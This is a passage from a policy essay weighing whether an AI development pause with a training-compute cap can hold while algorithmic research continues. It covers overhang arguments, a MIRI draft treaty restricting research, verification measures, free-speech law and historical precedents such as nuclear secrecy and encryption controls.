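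Limiting research compute is the only one of these options that also slows post-training, and the only one that delays the day when small clusters become dangerous. It also requires the most access to companies' daily work. That may be acceptable between a government and its own companies, but it is much harder to imagine American auditors reading the job records of Chinese laboratories, or the reverse. Rival governments could verify a falling cap most easily while dangerous runs still need thousands of chips.

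Perplexity could also help governments decide how fast to lower a cap. Inspectors could train a model every year with the same number of FLOP and the best methods they know of, and measure how much its score improves. With the slope of 0.093 that the MIT team measured for transformers, a 10% fall in avoidable error at constant compute corresponds to an efficiency gain of

(1/0.9)^(1/0.093) = about 3.1x

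The result depends on the floor, which is unknown. Suppose the score falls from 0.80 to 0.78. If the floor is 0.6, the avoidable error has fallen by 10% and the gain is 3.1x, but if the floor is 0.4, the error has fallen by 5% and the gain is 1.7x. Such a test would still be better than a rate fixed years in advance, although it too would miss any method that developers had kept secret.

Each of these limits also leaves an overhang of methods or chips that companies could put to use once the limit ends. Under a falling cap or a perplexity limit, researchers can keep discovering methods that nobody is yet allowed to use at full scale. Larsen and colleagues warn that such methods could leak to other developers, or let a company catch up very quickly once it no longer faces the limit. Limiting research compute leaves fewer unused methods, but more chips that a company can move back to research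 as soon as the rule ends. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to combine a perplexity limit with restrictions on pre-training research, although this gives up the advantage of leaving research free.

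## Whether free algorithmic research defeats the purpose of a pause

If algorithmic research stays free, a limit on training compute will eventually stop working. How much this matters depends on what governments want from the pause. Some supporters want to prevent a dangerous capability for decades. Others want a year or two to do safety work and build new institutions, or slower progress so that society can adapt.

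### Preventing a capability for decades

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until somebody can develop it safely, which could take decades. A cap on training compute can't do this by itself if algorithms keep improving at close to their past rate. The improvements would eventually use up even a large safety margin, and if regulators kept lowering the cap to keep up, it would eventually be too low to enforce.

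Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, argues that if training keeps getting more efficient, people will eventually be able to train a cutting-edge model on a laptop, even if that is decades away. For a rough idea of when, suppose that a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today and that a good laptop performs 10^13 useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10^20 in a year. Training would have to become about 1.6 million times more efficient for the laptop to train that model in a year. That would take about 13 years if efficiency triples every year, and about 32 years at the 1.57x annual gain that Patel and Han measured in small runs. There may be a minimum amount of computation that any training method needs, but nobody knows what it is.

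However, algorithmic research can be slow even when it is legal. By the earlier estimates, if governments cut research compute to a tenth and froze it there, a margin of 100 would last 13 to 15 years. When Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten severely limited everyone's computing power in a public forecasting tool, its date for the singularity moved from 2040 to no later than 2070. Both results depend on guessed inputs, but they suggest that scarce chips could delay progress by a decade or more without a ban on algorithmic research. Such research would defeat a long pause mainly if researchers also had plenty of chips.

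### A year or two for safety work

Amodei rejects a pause but wants slower progress, which he argues could give safety research and testing another year or two (Gan 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). A low cap on computing power can remain effective for that long despite unrestricted algorithmic research. With a margin of 500, it would hold for two years even if efficiency improved by 20x a year, though a freeze at the size of today's largest training run might not.

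It is much less certain that two years would be enough for the safety work. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that must make its final model 57 times less dangerous to stay under a monthly risk limit. With all its compute in safety research, the laboratory halves the danger every 2.9 months and needs about 17 months. If safety research were half as productive, the laboratory would need 34 months, more than the 30 months that Gan's model allows for development. These numbers are based on forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. For a short pause, this uncertainty may matter more than the efficiency rate.

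Cheating could also cut the pause short. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) looks at two countries that both stop frontier development while their chip stocks keep growing. The extra chips would let a country that secretly resumed work reach the frozen frontier sooner. In the paper's example, the weaker country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to almost 32 months.

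Gan counts only the growth in chips. Free research would presumably shorten these times, because a cheater could also use every newly published method. The payoffs in the model are assumptions, so the exact month is not reliable, but two years may be near the limit of what such an agreement could support.

### Time for society to adapt

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, proposed in *AI 2040*, aims to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). For the world to be ready, the date of any one capability matters less than how quickly new capabilities follow each other and how much warning people get.

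Free research does not necessarily defeat this aim. If training runs were capped at the size of today's largest, models would keep improving, but more slowly. That might even be better than a complete stop, because people could see and respond to each improvement. Under a much lower cap, new models would be weaker than existing ones for years, but people would still have a lot to adapt to. An interview summary by Reed calls this a "product overhang", meaning that society is far from fully using current models and could spend years learning to do so even if training stopped.

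The main threat to adaptation comes when the pause ends.

### The overhang argument

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry about overhangs with a worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and then ends completely. The argument against a pause goes like this:

1. The pause holds back the largest training runs, but companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods.
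2. When the pause ends, developers can use all the new chips and methods at once.
3. Capability rises within months by an amount that would otherwise have taken years.
4. Safety researchers and institutions get little or no time with the models in between, on which they could have found and fixed problems at lower risk.
5. The pause has therefore replaced gradual progress with sudden progress, and may have made the world less safe.

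Suppose governments freeze the size of the largest training run for two years, while algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and the chips available for one run grow 5x a year. The first rate is the usual low estimate, and the second is the past growth rate of frontier training compute, which might not continue during a pause. When the freeze ends, a developer can do a run 5 × 5 = 25 times larger, with methods 3 × 3 = 9 times more efficient, so effective compute jumps 225-fold from the last model before the freeze. If governments had also stopped algorithmic research, the jump would be 25-fold.

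During a freeze, developers could still train new models of the permitted size, so the ninefold gain from better methods would arrive gradually, and the full 225-fold increase would not necessarily come as a surprise. Under the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP, a new model would still be weaker than Grok 4 after two years, so the whole increase would come at once when the pause ended. The table sets the effective compute of the best model before the pause at 1 and leaves out improvements from post-training.

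| Rule during the two years | Best model just before the pause ends | Best model possible afterwards | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the largest run, research free | 9 | 225 | 25x |
| Cap far below the largest run, research free | 1 | 225 | 225x |
| Either limit, research stopped | 1 | 25 | 25x |

Free research therefore makes the sudden jump much larger under a strict cap, but not under a freeze.

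### Whether developers would catch up

Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that a pause would probably backfire. In her view, almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. Researchers learn to control AI by testing a model, correcting it and moving on to a slightly stronger one. During a pause they would work with old models for years, and afterwards they would have to deal with much stronger ones. Astral Codex Ten also quotes her prediction that competition from countries outside the pause would create political pressure to lift it quickly, making it difficult to end the pause gradually.

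Part of her case was that chip performance per dollar would keep doubling every two and a half years, which is 16x in a decade but only 1.7x in two years. Most of the 25-fold growth in the example would therefore have to come from companies buying far more chips, and a pause might change how many they want.

The main reply in *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from August 2023, is that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that drives AI progress, including chips, chip factories, research and new staff. Some of the missed work also has to happen in sequence, so developers might need almost as long to use up an overhang as they would have needed to make the same progress without a pause. The model by Whitfill and colleagues supports part of this argument, because algorithmic progress in the model slows when experiment compute grows more slowly.

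Commenters on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* were not convinced. One calculated that a three-year pause would bring 64x from hardware, 64x from algorithms and 8x from higher spending, or about 32,000x in total. The hardware figure is far too high. The commenter assumed a fourfold gain every year, based on two graphics cards released two years apart, but Belrose's rate gives 2.3x over three years. The commenter's better point was that companies also buy chips to run existing models and would keep doing so during a pause. That is more convincing now than in 2023, because AI companies have many more paying customers.

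Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a pause creates an overhang, with fast progress afterward, only if the restriction ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and if developers can then catch up with where they would have been. If they catch up fully, the pause causes no lasting delay, while if progress resumes at its old speed, the delay is as long as the pause. Stein-Perlman expects something in between, partly because developers learn from each generation of models. For example, a company will do better on a training run of 10^28 FLOP if it did one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier.

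The next table shows how the lasting delay from a two-year pause depends on what accumulates during the pause. It assumes that developers use all of it immediately when the pause ends, and that effective compute then grows by 15x a year as before.

| Yearly growth in chips | Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute available at the end | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 225x | none |
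| 5x | none | 25x | 10 months |
| 2x | 2x | 16x | 12 months |
| none | 3x | 9x | 14 months |
| none | none | 1x | 24 months |

The pause causes a lasting delay if it slows either chip purchases or research. If growth in each slows to 2x a year, half of the delay remains. Real delays would probably be somewhat longer than the table shows, because developers would need time to build and debug a training run 25 times larger than any before it.

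Even fast catch-up might not make a pause harmful. The risk model in Gan's paper on ceilings covers the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. If a laboratory pauses for the first year while its compute keeps growing, it finishes in month 23 by the paper's formula, recovering about seven of the twelve months. The probability of catastrophe still falls by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing during the pause, because the laboratory spends less time running each dangerous model as its AI improves. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the risk rises instead, because the laboratory is running a more dangerous model during the pause.

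These results assume that the danger of moving from one level of capability to the next doesn't depend on how fast developers do it. People who worry about overhangs believe that it does. If they are right, the benefit of an early pause shrinks and may disappear. The model shows that the argument depends on this assumption, but it cannot establish whether the assumption is true.

AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had jumped ahead after being held back while a key input kept improving, and found none. This is only mildly reassuring, because there can't be many cases in which people stopped using a technology's main input while that input became 25 times more plentiful. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* concedes that if catch-up growth were certain, it might be better not to pause now.

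### Which pauses the objection counts against

The overhang argument depends on the pause ending suddenly. If governments raised the cap by 5x a year instead of abolishing it, the largest permitted training run would take two years to grow 25-fold. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on capabilities.

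Developers also don't have to use all their accumulated chips for capabilities. Gan points out that if compute quadruples in a year, a laboratory that would have used half its compute to follow its original path can start a year late and follow the same path with an eighth. It could use the difference for safety research.

But governments may lose control of how a pause ends. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A collapse would also be worse the longer the pause had lasted, because the overhang would be larger. At the rates in the example, it is 15-fold after one year and about 760,000-fold after five, though growth would surely have slowed by then.

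Chip purchases contribute more to the overhang than research does. A pause that banned research but let companies keep buying chips would still leave a 25-fold overhang, while one that stopped chip purchases but allowed research would leave a ninefold overhang. The objection therefore applies to any pause that lets chips or research advances accumulate and then ends suddenly.

Only a pause that stops progress in both chips and algorithms completely avoids an overhang. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* says that a pause buys time only if it covers hardware, training runs, basic research on learning algorithms and even studies of the brain. Some supporters of a pause go further and count any pause that leaves an overhang as a failure by definition. For them, a successful pause would stop progress in both areas and end only when there was broad agreement that it was safe.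 This view is consistent, but it doesn't help a government that can get only a training cap. That government has to compare the cap with no pause at all, in which case developers would already be using the same chips and methods. A pause that allows free research is worse than no pause only if the jump at the end does more harm than the extra time did good.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Judging by the interests of people alive today, he often favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In a pause that short, unrestricted algorithmic research would have little time to weaken a compute cap or add to an overhang. But if AI systems were already doing most of the research by then, algorithms could improve much faster than 3x a year.

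### Discoveries that nobody can take back

Governments can disable or destroy surplus chips if a pause goes wrong, but they can't do the same to a published algorithm. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one suggestion for Plan A, which is to give each country kill switches for its rival's new chips, or to put new data centres in third countries where the rival could destroy them without starting a major war.

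This is why Barnett, in *The Closing Window* (August 2026), treats algorithmic progress as a threat to governments' ability to restrain AI later, even if they see no need to today. A new method can spread around the world before anyone realises how important it is, and enough such methods would probably make it infeasible to control AI by limiting compute.

Better algorithms also make hidden chips more useful. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. If methods improved by 3x a year, the other 1.5% could do as much after 3.8 years as all the chips could at the start. A ban on new chips would not reduce that threat.

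As a result, a short pause with free research can make a later, longer one harder. Suppose governments lift a two-year pause and then discover a serious danger. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3x a year during those two years, the old cap would have only a ninth of its original margin. But without the first pause, researchers would probably have made the same discoveries, and developers would also have built more powerful models. The fact that discoveries can't be undone is therefore a good reason to restrict research during a pause, but not to reject pausing altogether.

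Developers gain a lot from large collections of training data and practice tasks. These are easier to contain than a published formula because developers usually keep them secret and they are harder to pass on. If Ho is right that better data matters more than better algorithms, governments could hold back more of the progress than Barnett suggests by rating it "almost impossible" to reverse.

### What free research would contribute

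Government restrictions on research could make AI less safe. Belrose thinks capabilities research is almost impossible to separate from alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend. Her best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further, and which made language models both safer and more useful. According to Astral Codex Ten, she also warned that requiring safety researchers to get government approval would slow them down, just as drug regulation slows medicine.

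This is a serious problem for a pause meant solely to give safety research time. It applies less to work such as testing existing models or studying how they work inside, which doesn't require cheaper training. But a rule broad enough to cover every useful discovery about capabilities would probably cover some important safety research too.

More efficient methods would also make AI cheaper and easier to get. If efficiency improved 3x a year, a training run that costs $9 million today would cost $1 million in two years. A university, hospital or small country could then afford to train a model for its own needs, and would depend less on a few large companies. During a pause, this would be one of the main ways people could still get more out of AI.

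The methods that free algorithmic research produces would also help anyone trying to train a dangerous model, so this research is safest while the cap is still far below the computing power needed to train one.

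## What restricting algorithmic research would involve

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed proposal for restricting algorithmic research. Article VIII defines the restricted research, and Article IX describes how governments would enforce the rules. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about it, but they do not think a training cap alone would be enough.

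### Banned, monitored and free research

Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capability or dramatically reduce the compute needed
- ways to spread training across sites that nobody monitors, or to get around the training thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

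The rules on chips exist because better chips would make a secret data centre smaller and reduce its power use, making it harder for inspectors to detect.

A Research Controls division within the coalition's technical body would class each restricted activity as "controlled" or "prohibited". Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Prohibited research would have to stop, and nobody could fund, teach, publish or host it. The draft leaves the division to decide which research belongs in which class, and researchers could ask it to clarify or change the boundary. The emergency power to change the training thresholds also applies to this boundary.

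Research on specific applications remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities. The draft encourages work on applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

A separate rule in Article IV creates a list of approved training methods, the AI Technique Whitelist. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on this list, and inspectors would check this when they reviewed the code. The technical body's exceptions for uses such as medical technology could also cover safety evaluations, though the United States or China could veto any exception.

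Earlier calculations about a training cap assumed that developers can use every new method as soon as somebody discovers it. Under the draft's list, a developer in a monitored data centre could not use an unapproved method in a large run, however efficient it was. Secret discoveries would therefore mainly help people with hidden chips get around the cap.

Article IX of the draft requires each government to have an agency that stays in contact with researchers working near the boundary of restricted research, punishes violations, and runs a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft leaves the penalties to each government, but a footnote suggests exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence could count as a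 crime against humanity.

### Where the boundary falls

An optimizer is the rule for how much to adjust each weight during training. The draft lists optimizers among the methods used to create frontier models, but Article VIII covers only methods that "dramatically reduce" the compute needed, so research on a slightly better optimizer might be allowed. Few people would call a 1.2x gain in training efficiency dramatic, yet six such gains multiply to about 3x, the full yearly gain that worries the drafters. In their notes on the article, the drafters say that the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. That version would work better, but it could criminalize a student who improves the training of a tiny language model.

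A medical imaging model is a much easier case. The draft encourages this research, and a hospital would need no permission for a training run below 10^22 FLOP. For a larger run, it could use approved methods or ask for an exception. The case becomes harder if the hospital's researchers invent a network design for reading scans that works just as well on text. This is a realistic worry, since the inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translation, which is also a specific application.

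Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, is the hardest of these cases. Much of it involves running existing models, which the draft allows. But suppose a team discovers that some layers of a network are redundant, and that removing them makes training twice as efficient. The team would have to report this through the secure system and could probably not publish it. The report would then go to the Research Controls division, where every member government has a representative. Officials of rival governments would therefore learn of the discovery, and they might be the people most able to use it.

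The division would probably class most interpretability research as controlled. Article VIII's list of encouraged research does not mention safety research, which is a strange omission from an agreement meant to last until researchers have made AI safe. An explicit exemption would help, but a developer could then describe capabilities research as safety research.

### How governments would check

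Governments that don't trust each other would want evidence that the ban was working. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures, in four groups, that could provide this evidence or help prevent violations.

Eight of the measures target secret projects, including intelligence gathering, search warrants and rewards for whistleblowers. The rewards are modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a secret government project would also need a safe place to live, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

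Another twelve apply to organisations that declare themselves to inspectors, such as today's AI companies. OpenAI, for example, could keep selling access to its existing models but would have to stop its frontier research. Auditors could work there full time, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers doing controlled work would submit their results for review before publication.

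Five measures cover the use of known AI chips. The most valuable is probably checking training code for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might discover a new method on a few hidden chips and then want a large data centre to make full use of it, which would give inspectors a chance to notice it.

The last three aim to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. For example, an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data to make the model less useful for AI research.

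Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would work best against secret projects, and automated checks would work best against violations by declared organisations. Some of the other measures he lists look much weaker. For example, scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Nobody has tried these measures on AI research, and Scher ranked them by informal judgement. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban.

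The number of people to monitor depends on who counts as relevant. Six published models have 2,708 listed contributors in total, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. Governments could interview that many people regularly, though it would be a large operation.

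### How much research would slow

Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most companies and researchers obey the law and investors would leave the field. He calls the figure speculative, says it depends on credible enforcement, and does not estimate the resulting rate of progress.

Progress would probably fall by less than research effort. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so if nine out of ten teams stopped, the remaining team would still make some of the discoveries the others would have made. The exponent λ in the earlier research equation represents this effect. At its middle value of 0.5, a tenth of the effort leaves the square root of 0.1, or about 32%, of the former pace, and a hundredth leaves 10%. The remaining researchers could also concentrate on the most promising ideas and get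 help from existing AI systems.

Researchers working in secret could not publish or recruit openly, so they would have to rediscover what other secret groups already knew. They would also have few chips for large tests. Progress might therefore fall as much as research effort does, or more.

The table shows how long a margin of 100 lasts if research continues at a constant fraction of its former pace, with pace measured on a logarithmic scale. The column headings give the efficiency rate before the ban.

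| Pace of research under the ban | What might produce it | 3x a year | 6x a year | 20x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No effective ban | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 50% | Weak enforcement | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 32% | A tenth of the effort, λ = 0.5 | 13 years | 8.1 years | 4.9 years |
| 10% | A hundredth of the effort, λ = 0.5, or a tenth with λ = 1 | 42 years | 26 years | 15 years |
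| 1% | A hundredth of the effort, λ = 1 | 420 years | 260 years | 150 years |

The last row is not a safe basis for planning, because one unexpected discovery could invalidate it. A pace of 10% to 50% seems a reasonable range for an agreement that the major powers enforce. This range is a judgement, since no study has measured the effect of such a ban.

Even the middle of that range would make a large difference. If efficiency had been improving by 3x a year and progress slowed to 32% of that pace, it would improve by 1.41x a year, which is almost exactly the fastest rate at which a margin of 1,000 can last twenty years. A 100-fold gain, enough for 16 unmonitored H100s to finish in a week a training run that would otherwise take them two years, would then take 13 years instead of 4.2.

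### Secret research and research abroad

The ban is weakest against small experiments. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind AdamW, a widely used optimizer, took 1.76 × 10^19 FLOP in total. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed could repeat them in under 40 minutes. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

His main reply is that many ideas that work in small models fail in larger ones, so researchers need bigger tests, which are easier to detect. As with research under a low cap, this obstacle matters less to someone whose final run would also be small.

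A government would have more chips and better ways to hide them. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice most large research efforts, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons programme called Biopreparat for two decades after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. According to *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a 2025 review of precedents written with guidance from Scher, Biopreparat had dozens of facilities and employed tens of thousands of people. That treaty had no inspections, so an AI agreement with inspections might do better. But Barnett points out that governments may refuse to open classified research programmes to inspectors, so rivals could not tell whether those programmes included banned work.

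Research might also move abroad. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports a warning from technology leaders and scholars that a ban on superintelligence would be unenforceable and would drive research underground or towards less trustworthy states. Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped, and that somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. They would therefore press nearly every country to join and deny AI chips to those that refused. Researchers who emigrate can take their ideas but not a data centre, so chip controls would limit the damage without preventing it.

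AI systems could replace some of the researchers who stop working on algorithms, and copies of an AI system are harder to find than people. But monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

### Free speech and academic freedom

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech would be a major obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them, but probably not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine.

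Classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional, and to defend one, the government must show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. This would be especially hard for ordinary algorithmic progress, which consists largely of small improvements. No single paper on a slightly better optimizer immediately threatens public safety, even if a few years of such papers would defeat a training cap.

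The closest legal precedents for restricting algorithmic research involve encryption, which the United States once treated as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, sued because he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, and a federal court ruled in his favour in 1996. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. In 2000, another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, but that courts should also consider what the code can do.

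*Restricting Dangerous Research* concludes from the Bernstein case that courts would probably reject a ban on publishing algorithmic advances. Mark and Scher are more cautious because the ruling is not binding and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. They also think commercial research might get less protection than academic work. Scher is not neutral, since the proposal is his own, and MIRI describes the analysis as a starting point outside its expertise on its summary page for the project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025).

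Arguments by two legal scholars support opposite sides of the question of whether the First Amendment would allow restrictions on AI research. Robert Post objects to giving all speech the protection he thinks only public discourse deserves, which would leave more room to regulate corporate research. Eugene Volokh emphasises that the First Amendment also protects listeners, even when the speaker is a foreign propagandist, which would count against keeping research from its readers. Neither was writing about a ban on AI research.

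Mark and Scher write that the First Amendment does not cover computer hardware. Governments would therefore probably find it easier to defend a limit on the chips used for experiments than a ban on publishing the results.

### Safety research, surveillance and lost benefits

Nora Belrose's objection that safety and capabilities research are hard to separate applies to the classification system. Scher suggests that researchers doing controlled work register their plans in advance, with automated checks to keep the process quick. But he concedes that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. Reviewers who fear approving something dangerous would have good reason to delay unusual projects, including some that would have made AI safer.

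Europe's experience suggests that exemptions may not remove this problem. The EU AI Act tries to exempt scientific research, but *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that researchers face "a maze of exceptions" under it. Publishing a model alongside a paper may cancel the exemption and make the researchers liable. A ban with criminal penalties would need much clearer boundaries.

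Scher warns that bad actors could also use some of his measures to suppress political opponents or legitimate research. Whistleblower protection carries little risk of this, but the risk is much higher with monitoring software on researchers' computers and secured workplaces that ban personal devices. A government that already persecutes academics would gain a pretext for questioning them.

Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development is a greater threat to freedom, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, which they estimate could be as few as one to ten people, might hold unprecedented power. They would limit abuse of the restrictions through international controls, narrow legal powers and transparency. Their comparison is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely soon, because anyone who doubts that would see the surveillance as a certain harm accepted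 for a speculative benefit.

The ban would also prevent useful discoveries. Existing models would remain available, but the notes on Article VIII extend the ban to better algorithms for running them, and the article itself covers more efficient chips. AI might therefore stay more expensive to use and consume more electricity than necessary. Exemptions for medicine and other applications would preserve some benefits, though general-purpose research has often helped those fields too.

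### How earlier restrictions worked

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the strongest precedent for controlling information. It made data on nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material secret by default, even when a private person discovered the information. This "born secret" rule is still in force, though courts have not settled whether it is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

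The government rarely prosecuted anyone under the rule, and *Restricting Dangerous Research* considers the few prosecutions an important deterrent. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, only four years after the first American test, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. No terrorist group is publicly known to have one, probably more because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to get than because of secrecy. This makes the comparison with AI weak, since a bomb-maker with a stolen design still needs rare material and large facilities, while someone with a stolen training method can rent or buy ordinary AI chips. Nuclear secrets are also easier to recognise, because censors can look for particular measurements and designs.

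Scientists had some success with secrecy before the government imposed it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. This episode is a good argument for keeping a crucial result secret for a few years. AI has fewer such results, because developers can often reach similar efficiency by different methods.

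The 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering is the main example of scientists restricting themselves. Researchers called for a voluntary pause in 1974, and the conference replaced it with safety rules and a ban on the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Much of the field complied, but Soviet scientists continued during the pause. The comparison with AI fails mainly because most leading AI research is done by companies competing for enormous profits. Scientists could also resume most of their work within about a year of the call for a pause, whereas the MIRI draft might stop AI research for decades.

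Encryption is the closest technical comparison because encryption methods, like AI algorithms, are mathematics and software. The United States classed encryption as a munition in 1954, but academics published the main ideas of modern public-key encryption in the 1970s. In the 1990s, activists printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and one programmer released a free encryption program online. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its export restrictions on retail and open-source encryption software. This history counts against plans that rely on keeping published algorithms from spreading. However, the American government tried to control a technology that businesses needed, and it did so without the worldwide agreement or chip controls that the MIRI draft proposes.

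### Milder measures

Governments could start with funding and publication. From 2014 to 2017, the United States paused federal funding for some research that could make viruses more dangerous. A similar funding pause for AI research would affect universities but do little to restrict companies, which pay for most of the leading research themselves.

Publication limits would slow the spread of new methods more than their discovery. If five equally large laboratories that shared all their results stopped doing so, each would have only a fifth of the combined research effort to draw on. With λ at 0.5, each would progress at about 45% of the former pace. A margin of 100 that would last 4.2 years with algorithms improving 3x a year would then last 9.4 years. The real slowdown would be much smaller, because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret and the 3x rate partly reflects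 that.

Better laboratory security could delay secret projects that rely on stolen methods. Scher thinks the methods available from published research might be only several months behind the frontier, so the delay could be short. Important secrets are often small enough for an employee to remember, and company security is unlikely to keep out a determined government. Secrecy would also make it harder for regulators to measure how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

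Governments could also pay AI researchers to do other work. In 1994, a group of governments established a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, partly to discourage them from selling their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. This would give many of the people most able to weaken a cap on computing power a good reason not to, though it would not stop a determined government or a committed enthusiast.
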